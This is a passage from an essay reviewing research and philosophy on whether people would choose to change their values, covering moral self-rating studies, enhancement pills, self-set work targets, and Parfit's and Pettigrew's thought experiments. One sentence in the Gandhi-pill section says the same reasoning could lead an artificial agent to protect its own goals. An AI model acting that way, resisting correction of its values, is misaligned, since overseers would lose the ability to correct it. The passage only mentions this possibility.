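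There is good evidence that people overrate their own morals, at least compared with other people's. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, had online participants rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, on a seven-point scale. Participants gave themselves an average of 6.1 for trustworthiness and gave the average person 4.3. For sociability, they rated themselves lower than the average person, at 4.3 compared with 5.0.

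A gap of this kind doesn't by itself prove that anyone is irrational. People know themselves better than they know strangers, so a cautious judge would place strangers nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how large a gap caution could justify:

1. They measured how closely each participant's self-ratings matched the average self-ratings of the whole group. The closer the match, the better a participant's own traits serve as a guide to what other people are like.
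2. They used this match to infer how participants would have rated themselves if their ratings of the average person had been sensible guesses based on their own traits.
3. They compared these inferred self-ratings with the real ones, looking at how steeply each rose as a trait became more desirable.

The match was closest for moral traits, because nearly everyone claimed to be honest and fair, so participants had the least reason to rate others much lower. For each extra point of desirability, their self-ratings on moral traits rose by 0.76 points, although their opinion of the average person justified a rise of only 0.25. For traits such as warmth and sociability, the two figures were almost identical, at 0.56 and 0.57. Of the 270 participants in this analysis, 90% inflated their self-ratings more than they could justify on moral traits, 81% on traits such as competence and diligence, and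 50% on sociability.

Tappin and McKay found that participants judged others by a harsher standard than themselves, but they could not check who really was honest. They point out that it may be prudent to assume strangers are less trustworthy than they really are. They also did not ask whether participants wanted to change, and a person can think herself better than most and still want to improve. Still, their finding suggests why so few people see moral shortcomings in themselves. They also cite research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people. If that is typical, the people who do the most harm may be as satisfied with their morals as everyone else.

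### How the question shapes the answer

People sound much more interested in morality when they are asked instead to name one change that would make them more moral. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people across two studies to describe such a change in their own words. Of these, 954 were visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website, and 864 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023, *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral*).

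The most common wish was to be more compassionate, followed by being less reactive and more honest. One participant wrote of wanting to be kinder to others in daily life. People spoke more often of doing more good than of doing less harm, which may mean they overlooked what they were doing wrong.

These answers are consistent with the earlier surveys. Sun, Wilt and colleagues asked specifically for a moral change, so the answers show which moral changes participants preferred, but not whether they would choose compassion over a trait such as confidence. Kara-Yakoubian notes that the researchers acknowledged a further limitation, that they asked about changes people would like to make and not changes people were already trying to make.

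People mention changing themselves less often when they are freer to name other goals. In *On the efficacy of volitional personality change in young adulthood*, researchers asked 1,468 students to list three goals for the year, and only 20% included a change to their personality, far fewer than the 78% who wanted more of a Big Five trait when given a list. Limiting the number of changes also affects what people choose. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, people who could choose only three changes preferred sociability to assertiveness, productivity to responsibility, and less anxiety to fewer mood swings. People can sincerely want to change a trait and still rank that change below almost all their other goals.

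Even people who named a moral change often wanted it for their own sake. In Sun, Wilt and colleagues' studies, the best predictor of people's motivation to change was how much they believed the change would improve their own well-being. Sun told Washington University in St. Louis that nearly half of the participants in the first study said they were most motivated for their own sake, and 16% for their immediate family's. Friends, acquaintances and people in general ranked lower. A poor motive for changing needn't spoil the result, as Douglas's example of the neo-Nazi shows. But when people change out of self-interest, the direction of the change depends on what they expect to benefit them. Participants generally expected fewer benefits from honesty, for themselves and for others, and some may have thought that giving up white lies would hurt people.

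All these surveys may overstate people's interest in morality, because it sounds good to want to be kinder. They may also understate it, because people who say they want to be more honest imply that they aren't honest enough now, and some may prefer not to admit that, whereas asking for a better memory admits little. It is hard to know which bias is larger, so the surveys are better evidence of people's priorities than of how strongly they want any one change.

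### Pills, programmes and advertisements

The surveys so far did not specify how the change would happen. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. They found that people were much more reluctant to take a drug for traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than for less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to a summary on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, few people wanted to improve their empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted better rote memory, mathematical ability and wakefulness.

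Riis and his co-authors also asked whether people found each improvement morally acceptable. People's answers strongly predicted whether they wanted the drug to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. So even if everyone accepted Douglas's argument that it is permissible for Smith to take a pill to weaken his bad motives, few people might choose to take one.

Readers of Hanson's post offered explanations unrelated to identity. Several thought that asking for more empathy amounts to admitting a lack of it. One reader first rejected becoming kinder because he imagined being kinder in every encounter, including those where he was already kind enough. He thought it was a great idea once he imagined becoming more sensitive to situations that call for kindness. These are only blog comments, but they point to a difficulty in the research, which is that survey questions about "more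 kindness" don't specify how people would change.

People became more interested in changing a fundamental trait when advertising taglines presented a drug as *enabling* their fundamental self instead of *enhancing* it, and their preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared. People may therefore be willing to become kinder if they can think of it as becoming who they really are. But the drug was the same under both taglines, so a seller with worse aims could use the same framing. Preferences that a tagline can change are also poor evidence of what people would settle on after thinking about it.

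People dislike pills for moral purposes even when they are told that the pills are safe and effective. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, gave 293 Americans a story about a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil and whose school offers a four-week programme to increase empathy. In some versions the bully was the respondent's own child, and in others the victim was. The programme was either a daily video game or a daily pill based on oxytocin, and the story described both as equally safe and effective.

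On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the bully taking part was 42 points higher for the game than for the pill. Respondents' willingness to take part themselves differed by 39 points. They also favoured a compulsory pill about 13 points more when somebody else's child would have to take it.

Specker and colleagues also asked for reasons. In about a third of the 202 comments giving reasons against the programme, respondents said that drugs shouldn't be used for such a purpose. Others called the programme superficial, doubted it would work, or wanted to try something else first. Some respondents also worried about safety, despite the assurances in the story, so part of the gap reflects disbelief rather than moral objection. Parents may also be unusually cautious about giving drugs to children, though respondents' answers about themselves suggest this isn't the whole explanation.

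Self-control was the most popular choice in Gander and Wagner's training programme, but few participants in Riis and his co-authors' study wanted to improve it with a drug. The two groups differed in age, country and what they had volunteered for, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a person may want to change a trait but refuse a particular way of changing it. Low demand for empathy pills is therefore weak evidence that people don't want more empathy.

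### Whether wanting to change works

People who want to change tend to change a little. In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), the psychologist Nathan Hudson and a colleague ran two 16-week experiments. Participants who began with the goal of increasing a Big Five trait tended to report increases in both that trait and the daily behaviour that goes with it.

In *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020), Hudson and his colleagues pooled 12 of their studies, with 2,238 participants, and compared people who had strong goals to change a trait with people who had average ones. Over 16 weeks, those with strong goals gained about 0.16 of a standard deviation more in extraversion and emotional stability. The extra gain was only about 0.05 for openness and for agreeableness, the trait that includes compassion and consideration for others. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of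 0.16 would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 56% of it, and a gain of 0.05 would move them above about 52%. So the trait that has most to do with how people treat others was one of the two they had least success in changing. The pooled figures don't show whether people began with less room to improve in agreeableness or whether kindness is harder to practise than sociability.

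*Moral Migration* looked at empathy in particular. It recorded people's goals, then measured their empathic concern (feeling for others) and perspective-taking (seeing things from another person's point of view) every week for 15 weeks. Most participants wanted more of both, especially perspective-taking, and those who wanted more tended to gain it faster than those who didn't.

The researchers also tracked participants' "moral foundations", the considerations people treat as morally important, such as harm, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. As people became more empathic, they moved towards what the researchers call an individualising morality, which stresses harm and fairness and is more typical of liberals. The participants had asked for more empathy, not for different moral views. Some may have welcomed the shift, but a conservative who set out to understand her neighbours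 better might not have wanted her politics to change.

These results can mislead because nearly all of them rest on people's descriptions of themselves. Someone who has said he wants to be more empathic may be inclined to believe a few months later that he is. This is a serious weakness for moral traits. In Gander and Wagner's German sample, people's ratings of their own honesty correlated at only 0.17 with ratings by their partners, friends and relatives, the lowest figure for any of the 24 strengths, compared with a median of 0.37. A person's report that she has become more honest is therefore weak evidence unless someone else confirms it.

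A link between a goal and a later change also doesn't show that the goal caused the change. A student who has just moved to a new city may want to be more outgoing, but become so only because she keeps meeting people. A man surveyed during an unusually irritable week may say he would like to be kinder, then return to normal without trying. Researchers can't easily test whether goals cause change with an experiment, because they can't randomly assign people's wishes.

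Researchers can, however, assign help at random. Byerly describes a 2021 trial with 1,523 participants, in which one group used a smartphone app that encouraged a change they had chosen. The app prompted them to make if-then plans, showed them educational videos and helped them reflect on their progress. They reported more of the change they wanted, other people noticed it too, and it lasted for at least three months. The trial is better evidence than the pooled studies, because the groups differed only by chance at the start and the researchers didn't rely on self-report alone. It supports the claim that people can change with help, but doesn't show that wanting to change is enough.

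Effort also seems to matter. *You Have to Follow through* (Hudson, 2018) followed 377 people for up to 16 weeks and found that those who did more of the things typical of the trait they wanted also grew more in that trait. This fits Aristotle's account of habituation. The finding also means that people who don't care much about becoming kinder are unlikely to choose that change, and unlikely to keep up the practice if they do. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, the largest changes were in anxiety, sociability, productivity and organisation. The first three are also what people prefer when they can pick only a few changes.

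### If changing were cheap and effortless

The evidence supports the optimist's second premise better than the third. When asked, most people say they want to be somewhat more compassionate or honest, and very few want to be less so. Their wishes therefore lean toward moral improvement. But they rarely act on those wishes as long as each change takes months of effort and competes with goals like becoming calmer or more productive.

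If changing oneself were cheap and effortless, moral improvement would compete much less with other changes. A person who can make only one change may never choose kindness, but someone who could make twenty in an afternoon would have little reason to leave it out. Sun and Berman's participants didn't expect moral improvement to hurt them, and Gander and Wagner's wanted at least a little more of every strength. Easier change would therefore probably bring ordinary people some moral improvement that we wouldn't predict from surveys of their priorities. The case for optimism might be stronger still if people could change only their values, since they couldn't choose to cure anxiety or improve memory instead. But they could still choose more ambition or a stronger desire for status over more compassion, and hardly any of these studies compared those choices.

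But even if changing were easy, people who see no fault in themselves would have no reason to do it, and those who most need to change seem no more likely than others to be dissatisfied. Specker and colleagues' imaginary pill was easy, safe and effective, yet many people rejected it, some because it seemed too superficial to be a real solution. People might get used to such methods, as they have to antidepressants, but until then they might trust the easiest ones least.

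Some changes people want for selfish reasons would also benefit others. The father with the violent temper might choose self-regulation for the sake of his career, and his children would be as safe as if he had chosen it for them. Being less reactive was also the second most common moral goal that Sun, Wilt and colleagues recorded. But more self-control would also help Rai's reluctant avenger to kill, and greater efficiency helps a swindler as much as a nurse. If people used their new power mainly to pursue their existing aims more effectively, the effect on others would depend on those aims.

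## Whether choosing one's own goals makes people more productive

Optimists about control over values claim, among other things, that it would make people more productive. This can mean three different things. For example, a student might write a better essay if she picks her own topic, write more if she gives her phone to a flatmate until she has finished, or, if she could edit her desires, make herself enjoy writing essays. Only the last requires her to change what she cares about, so most of the evidence on goals and deadlines bears only indirectly on control over values.

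### Working toward goals of one's own

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people work best when they experience what they do as their own choice. It places motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous. A cleaner who scrubs the floor only because a supervisor is watching has a controlled motive. Intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake, is the clearest autonomous motive, but a nurse who dislikes night shifts also has an autonomous motive if she works them willingly because she believes in caring for the sick.

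In 1999 the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot applied this idea to personal goals. They called a goal self-concordant if a person pursues it because it fits her lasting interests and values, rather than from guilt or outside pressure. People can choose goals that aren't self-concordant, as when someone chooses to study law because she can't face disappointing her father. She could fix the mismatch by finding a different goal or, with enough control over her values, by making herself care about law.

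Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* that people who enjoy a task should perform better because they are more likely to choose it, put more effort into it and continue after the rewards stop. To test whether they do, the researchers combined 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering 212,468 people. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, so differences in motivation accounted for roughly 4% to 20% of the differences in performance.

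Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. The researchers had expected something like this, because good work tends to need judgement and personal investment, whereas a task like assembling boxes mostly needs persistence. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less when rewards depended directly on performance. A teacher who came to love teaching might therefore improve more than a packer who came to love packing, especially if the packer was already paid per box.

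These are correlations, and Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge that performance may also affect motivation. People often enjoy what they are good at. They can also enjoy tasks that someone else gave them, so the results don't show that choosing the goal is what helps. The results also don't show whether pay would work better. Irsova's meta-analysis of economics experiments on financial incentives finds only a weak effect on performance, even in the laboratory, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That finding doesn't show that choosing one's own goals has a strong effect.

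Experiments in which students set their own goals address the question more directly. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2020) reports two such experiments with about four thousand students. In one, asking students to set a goal for their performance in a course had a small positive effect on that performance, which could easily have been due to chance. In the other, asking students to set a goal for completing online practice exams led them to complete more, and there was some evidence that they also did better in the course.

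The size of the improvement in course performance is less certain. Clark, Gill and colleagues (2017) reported in an earlier version of the work that the extra practice had caused the improvement, but in the published version they describe it as only marginally significant. Roy and Saha (2019), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator for Student Performance*, found a similar contrast in a smaller setting, where students could revise their targets during the semester. Goals for actions motivated the students, but goals for performance had no significant motivating effect.

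Students set both kinds of goal themselves, so choosing a goal is not enough to make it work. A student can decide today to do a practice exam, but her grade also depends on her ability and on what the examiner asks. Clark and colleagues interpret their results through present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and pleasures, and loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. On this account, falling short of a goal feels like a loss, so setting one gives the student a reason to work now, even if the goal doesn't express anything she deeply values.

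The experiments compared students who set goals with students who weren't asked to set any, so they don't show that the same students would have done worse with goals a teacher chose for them.

### Guarding against one's own lapses

A self-imposed penalty can also involve money. For *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan worked with a data entry firm in Mysore, India, for 13 months to see whether workers would choose such a penalty. Their main results come from 102 workers over eight months. The standard contract paid 0.03 rupees for each data field entered accurately, plus 15 rupees for turning up.

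On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. A worker who reached it earned the standard rate, but one who fell short earned half that rate for everything she had entered that day. With a target of 5,000 fields, for example, 5,000 accurate fields would earn her 150 rupees, but 4,900 would earn her 73.5 instead of the usual 147. Economists call such a contract "dominated", because it never pays more than the standard one and sometimes pays less. Workers could refuse it by setting a target of zero.

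A worker who weighed effort against pay in the same way every day would have no reason to accept the target. Suppose the firm will pay her on Saturday for Thursday's work. Let D(n) be how much she values something *n* days away, compared with having it now. On Wednesday the effort is one day away and the pay is three, so she values a rupee of pay, relative to the effort, at D(3)/D(1). On Thursday she values it at D(2)/D(0). If she discounts the future at a constant daily rate, the two ratios are equal, and she will work as hard on Thursday as she wanted to on Wednesday. But if she discounts the near future more steeply, the second ratio is smaller, and on Thursday she will want to work less hard than she had wanted to the day before. By accepting a target in advance, she can put pressure on herself to work harder when Thursday comes.

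Workers who were present chose a positive target on 36% of the occasions when they had the option. This rate varied among workers. About 16% never set a target, while the quarter who set targets most often did so at least 60% of the time. Having the option raised average output by 2%, which implies a gain of about 6% when workers used it.

Kaur and her co-authors later raised the piece rate by a third on randomly chosen days, and output rose by 11%. At that rate, the same 6% gain would take an 18% pay rise. They conclude that workers valued their wages, relative to the effort of earning them, at least 18% more when they chose the contract than when they were doing the work.

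The option mainly helped workers who seemed to need it. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different weekly paydays, and output was 8% higher at the end of the pay week than at the beginning, as expected if people steeply discount distant rewards. Workers whose output rose more than average on paydays were 14 percentage points more likely to choose the dominated contract, and having the option raised their output by about 9%. The other workers showed no clear gain. Many workers tried the contract at first, but the two groups' choices differed more after two months of experience, so workers seem to have learned whether it suited them.

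If workers wanted to restrain themselves in advance, they should have been keener to set targets the evening before a workday than that morning, but they were about equally keen. Kaur and her co-authors suggest this was because workers knew more by the morning about problems such as a slow network, which could make them miss a target through no fault of their own. When there was little uncertainty of this kind, workers did prefer to set targets the evening before. The researchers came up with this explanation only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

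The experiment also compared self-set targets with imposed ones by giving workers one of three fixed targets on some days. The lowest made no difference to output, but the middle and highest raised it by about 4% and 6%, more than the average gain from letting workers choose. Workers missed the imposed targets 9% to 14% of the time, compared with 3% for targets they had set themselves. Imposed targets did not significantly increase earnings, whereas the option to set a target the evening before increased them by about 3%. The estimates for the imposed targets are imprecise, and some workers may have earned more under them. An employer who cared only about output would have preferred the highest imposed target, but workers could be more confident of earning more with targets they set themselves.

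Smaller experiments on self-restraint have had similar results. In one cited by Kaur and colleagues, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) hired university students to proofread texts over three weeks and found that letting them set their own intermediate deadlines improved their performance. The Mysore study is more persuasive because its workers were earning their living and risked half a day's pay if they chose a target.

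Neither study shows that people changed their desires. A worker with a target may be as tempted as ever to stop typing, just as the addict who has himself locked in a room may still crave the drug. The evidence supports giving people more power over their conduct, which may provide much of the benefit without any power over their values.

### Choosing to want to work

Of the 70 Mysore workers who answered a survey at the end of the experiment, 76% agreed that on some days they didn't work as hard as they would like, and 73% thought rules against absence would help them come to work more often. A worker who accepts a penalty in order to work harder would presumably be glad to lose the temptation to slack, because she would no longer have to resist it or risk the penalty. People also generally prefer becoming more productive to becoming more moral, which suggests that many would choose to want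 to work.

However, a reluctant worker could end her conflict either by making herself like the work or by making herself care less about the money. The Mysore workers wanted to type more because they wanted to earn more. Someone who could edit any of her desires might decide that a cheaper life with more leisure suited her better, and she would then have no reason to become more productive. Her choice could also depend on when she made it, since a worker who sets an ambitious target on Wednesday evening might prefer to be rid of her ambition on Thursday afternoon.

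In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large survey on enhancing people's productivity, which covered 5,556 American adults in October 2025. Each respondent read about one hypothetical gene edit or implant that would improve skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or mental abilities such as memory and concentration. The descriptions of mental improvements mentioned study, job productivity and career opportunities. The researchers randomly varied other features, including whether the 1% risk was of mild or severe side effects and whether the technology would restore a normal ability or raise it above normal.

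About 53% of respondents said they would adopt the technology they had read about, with 58% saying so for health, 51% for productivity and 48% for appearance. Describing the same technology as an enhancement instead of a restoration lowered the share willing to adopt it by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as replacing mild side effects with severe ones.

The researchers then asked those who had turned down a health or productivity technology whether a larger benefit would change their minds. For productivity, respondents could name any pay rise up to a doubling of their salary, or say they would refuse regardless of the benefit. About 28% of all respondents who had read about health or productivity said they would refuse regardless of the benefit, as did about 33% of those who had read about productivity. Refusal depended much more on whether the technology went beyond normal ability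 than on how severe the side effects were. Explaining their answers in their own words, 26% of these respondents mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, more than five times the share among people who would adopt.

The survey is only indirect evidence about control over values. It tested no moral traits, and a better memory or longer concentration doesn't make anyone want to work. The technologies were also imaginary, so respondents risked nothing by saying yes or no. Demand might be lower for a technology that changed what people care about, as Riis and his co-authors' findings on drugs suggest. But the survey does show that a large minority would refuse to alter themselves to become more productive, even for a great deal of money. It is therefore doubtful that everyone would choose to become more industrious, even if changing were easy.

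### Whether other people benefit

On a scale from 0 to 10, the American respondents expressed about half a point more ethical concern about productivity uses than about cosmetic uses. Nothing else in the survey raised concern as much, including severe side effects and changes that children would inherit. Yet the respondents wanted less regulation of productivity uses, by about one point out of ten, and were less willing to tax people who used them and more willing to subsidise them.

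Immordino and colleagues think this is because respondents worried about fairness, not safety. Compared with those who read about cosmetic uses, respondents agreed more strongly that it would be unfair if only people who could afford the technology benefited, and that it would make it harder to move up in society. Someone with these worries may want a subsidy instead of a ban. Most people wanted the technologies to be legal with oversight, and only about 6% wanted to prohibit them.

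Wider access would answer one objection, but some gains in productivity still wouldn't be good for others. Some of the benefit is competitive, as when Douglas's more intelligent applicant takes a job from someone else, although the people she serves may be better off. People also have limited time, so a father who makes himself love his job may write better reports but see his children less, and a study of his output would measure only the reports.

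The aim of the work matters even more. Coming to love their work may help a chemist find a treatment sooner, but it may also help a lobbyist delay a ban on a poison. Self-determination theory predicts that both will work harder and longer if they believe in what they do, whether or not their beliefs are right. An optimist can reply that most paid work is useful to someone, because customers don't usually pay for things they don't want. Harder work therefore probably does some good on average, but it can also harm people who aren't customers, such as those who breathe a factory's smoke and buy nothing from it.

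Even when the work is useful, the worker may not get much of the gain. In Mysore, workers received a fixed sum for each accurate field, so those who chose targets were paid for their extra output. A salaried employee who made herself want to stay until eight every evening might work the extra hours for no extra pay. Employers have good reason to welcome this. *A self-determination theory-based meta-analysis* of research on salespeople (Good, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) observes that companies spend heavily on monitoring and paying their sales staff, and that executives still puzzle over how to motivate them. If salespeople could choose to love selling, executives would no longer have this problem, and companies could perhaps pay lower wages.

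Suppose an insurance seller changes her values to suit her job because her manager hints that it would help her career. Her goal at work would now be self-concordant, meaning that it fits her own values. She might work better and enjoy it more, and she would sincerely say that the job suited her values. But the customers she sold unsuitable insurance to would be worse off, and her enthusiasm might make her less likely to notice. If her colleagues then had to match her to keep their jobs, they could feel pressure to change their values too, even if they had been content with them.

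Greater self-control could help colleagues in other circumstances. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2010), in *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements*, argue that many workplace arrangements make more sense if workers have trouble working as hard as they would like. Fixed hours, close supervision and the threat of dismissal can all help them do so. In a later model, the same economists find that when some workers have this trouble, the others may also have to accept closer monitoring or stricter incentives. If so, people who overcame their procrastination might make it possible for their more disciplined colleagues to work under fewer rules, though employers might keep the rules and take the extra output as well.

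## By whose values a change of values is judged

The insurance seller who made herself love her job would call the change an improvement. A year earlier she might have called it selling out, and her customers would probably agree with her earlier self. To say that someone's values have improved, one needs a standard. There are three obvious candidates:

1. The values she held before the change.
2. The values she holds after it.
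3. A standard independent of both, such as how well things go for everyone her choices affect.

Judging a change by a person's old values often gives the same result as judging it by her new ones, as it would if a father with a violent temper became calmer. The results differ when she changes her mind about what is important. Bricker observes in *Prudence* that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept of it at another.

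### The landowner and the pill

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married.

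The other case, made famous by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains why Gandhi refuses it. He expects that the pill would make him want to murder people, that he would then do so, and that more people would die. By his current values this is bad, so he declines. It makes no difference to him that he would be content with his new desires. The same reasoning could lead an artificial agent to protect its own goals.

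### Judging by the old values

Losing his socialism would be a disaster by the young Russian's values. Parfit (1984) retold the story in *Reasons and Persons* and had the young man call the older one his "corrupted later self". In the 1973 version, the young man said only "later self". The word "corrupted" reflects the young man's values, since the older man would say he had grown up.

Most readers probably side with the socialist and Gandhi, but they may do so because they dislike murder and sympathise with peasants. Suppose a young heir despises his tenants and has noticed that the men in his family grow soft-hearted with age. He signs a document that forbids him to give away any land, and has his wife promise never to release him from it. Or suppose someone offers a hired killer who enjoys his work a pill that would make him gentle. He can reason as Gandhi does and refuse it because he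 would kill fewer people afterwards. If a change of values is judged by the old values, the heir and the killer are as right as the socialist and Gandhi.

The standard therefore blocks moral learning. If Wilfred Owen could have protected his enthusiasm for the war from change before he left to fight, his values at the time would have given him a reason to do it.

Some people's values leave more room for correction. A woman may care about treating others well and admit that she doesn't fully know what this takes. Her present values allow her to welcome a change she doesn't yet understand, if she has reason to trust whoever or whatever is changing her. The hired killer may also wish he were a better man, in which case his old values give him reasons both to take the pill and to refuse it. So people resist improvement most strongly when they are sure their values are already right, and some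 of those people are badly wrong.

Parfit also considers how much authority an earlier self has. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend may refuse him even when he begs, because addiction clouds his judgement. But most people think someone whose judgement is clear can release others from promises they made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

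The middle-aged Russian isn't drunk, addicted or confused. In Parfit's view, his wife can believe her promise still binds her only if she believes she made it to someone who is, in a sense, no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this natural, though he accepts that no fixed criteria determine when one self ends and another begins. Her belief explains her loyalty, but it would give her the same reason to be loyal to the heir who despised his tenants.

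### Judging by the new values

Almost any change of values can count as an improvement when judged by the values a person ends up with, if it also leaves her with desires that are easy to satisfy. The older Russian is probably glad to have become sensible, and he will enjoy his land if he gets it back. Gandhi would be glad of the pill once he had taken it. A servant who stops wanting his freedom because he can't get it has lost nothing, judged by his new values. His preference is adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to what is available.

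The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a practical version of the problem. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding anything, and one test counts a nudge as legitimate if the people it steers would approve of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that some nudges lead to experiences that change people's values, so that these people will approve afterwards only because of the change.

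However, a person who acquires new values does not always approve of the choice that led to them. Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and will prefer being married if she stays single. Whichever she chooses, she will have made a mistake by the values she ends up with.

Richard Arneson's example of manipulated desires shows both the standard's appeal and its flaw. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Because these are easy to get, he would satisfy more desires over his lifetime. If satisfaction is all that makes a life good for the person who lives it, he should take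 the pill and leave Sam. John Rawls thought that such a view would turn people into "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for the promise of greater overall satisfaction.

Some philosophers respond that satisfying a preference is good only if the person already has it, or will have it whatever she chooses. On this view, creating a preference and then satisfying it adds no value. Arneson would love sermons only if he took the pill, so satisfying that love can't make up for what he loses. Gandhi's pleasure in killing would likewise count for nothing.

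The Russian's case is different because he doesn't choose to become a cynic, and he will become one whether or not he signs the document. His later wish to keep the land therefore counts, even on this stricter view. The view protects people from desires that a choice would create, but not from gradual changes in their values that they didn't choose.

The view that satisfying newly made preferences adds nothing also has a drawback. A parent who comes to love a child, or someone who learns to love music, may get decades of happiness from it. On this view, neither can count that happiness as a reason for the change, except to the extent that they already wanted it. A milder version would count new satisfactions but require them to exceed the losses by some margin. The parent and the music lover could then count their happiness, but Arneson should still leave Sam if the pill were pleasant enough.

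### A standard independent of both

Both standards leave out the peasants and Gandhi's victims, except when the person who changes cares about them. An independent standard can include them directly. If the standard is how well things go for everyone affected, the Russian's loss of his ideals is bad if the peasants would have lived better with the land, whatever he thinks at twenty-five or at fifty. By the same standard, Gandhi should refuse his pill and the killer should take his, so it handles the reversed cases well.

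The older Russian might defend keeping the land by arguing that the peasants would divide it into plots too small to live on. He could check this factual claim against what happened on other estates. He might also say that the land is his by right, and that his family's claim matters more than how well his tenants eat. Facts about farming wouldn't settle this, so his wife would have to give him a moral argument, starting from values that she already has and might need to question.

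Even if there is a correct moral standard, people may not follow it when they choose their values. Huck Finn would have made himself worse while trying to do his duty. Gandhi refuses his pill because his present values oppose murder, not because he has compared them with an independent standard. If the hired killer reasons the same way, he stays a killer. That a right answer exists therefore supports the optimistic case only to a limited extent, because people must also know roughly what the answer is and care about it.

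### Weighing past, present and future selves

Old values and new values both give bad results when used alone, so a natural response is to combine them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that someone facing a choice that will change her values should use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He rejects several simpler ideas, including the claim that a person's fundamental values don't really change.

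Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) describes a person as a collective of selves with different values, in which the present self holds power for a time and then hands it on. On this view, the present self must give some weight to future selves, because they will live with its decisions, though it may favour its own values a little. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Pettigrew accepts that these duties don't determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

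In the Russian's case, the choice could depend on the weights. Suppose the young man rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man rates giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 8. If *w* is the weight on the young man's values, giving the land away scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*), and keeping it scores 8(1 − *w*). With equal weights, the scores are 6 and 4, so he should give it away. If *w* is a quarter, they are 4 and 6, so he should keep it. The two options score equally when *w* is three eighths. The calculation also assumes that both men's ratings are on the same scale, which is about as hard to establish as it is for two different people.

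Gandhi's case is more troubling. If he has to give some weight to the self who would exist after the pill, he has to give some to that self's enthusiasm for murder. He could keep that weight small, but a long enough life of murders that he found very satisfying might still outweigh his present objections. This isn't a fair complaint if the question is only how a person should run her own life, since she can have separate moral duties to other people. But the average counts only a person's own selves. In the Russian's case, it includes the young socialist and the middle-aged cynic but leaves out the peasants, so it is not a test of moral improvement.

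Bykvist's answer is also about prudence, meaning what is good for the person who chooses. He argues that her feelings about a life count only if she has them while leading it. The woman who would regret either choice should therefore compare how she would feel about marriage while married with how she would feel about single life while single. Her longing for the life she didn't choose does not count, so she may have a reason to prefer one option even though she would regret both.

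The rule is a sensible way to choose between marriage and single life. But if Gandhi used it to decide whether to take the pill, he would compare his feelings about his peaceful life with the killer's feelings about a violent one, and the killer might be happier. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also argues that theories that base a person's good on what she wants risk incoherence if her preferences determine what is better for her and her desires determine what is good for her. If he is right, philosophers who want to average or compare the satisfactions of different selves may first need a clearer account of what each self's satisfaction is.

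### What people would value if they knew more

Another way to improve on a person's present values is to ask what she would value under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed this as a way to decide what a very powerful AI should aim for. Roughly, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

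Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so in a sense he already wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, supposedly to protect other people but in fact because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of what Fred wants in this deeper sense, and suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, such regret would seem as ordinary as regret about choosing the wrong box.

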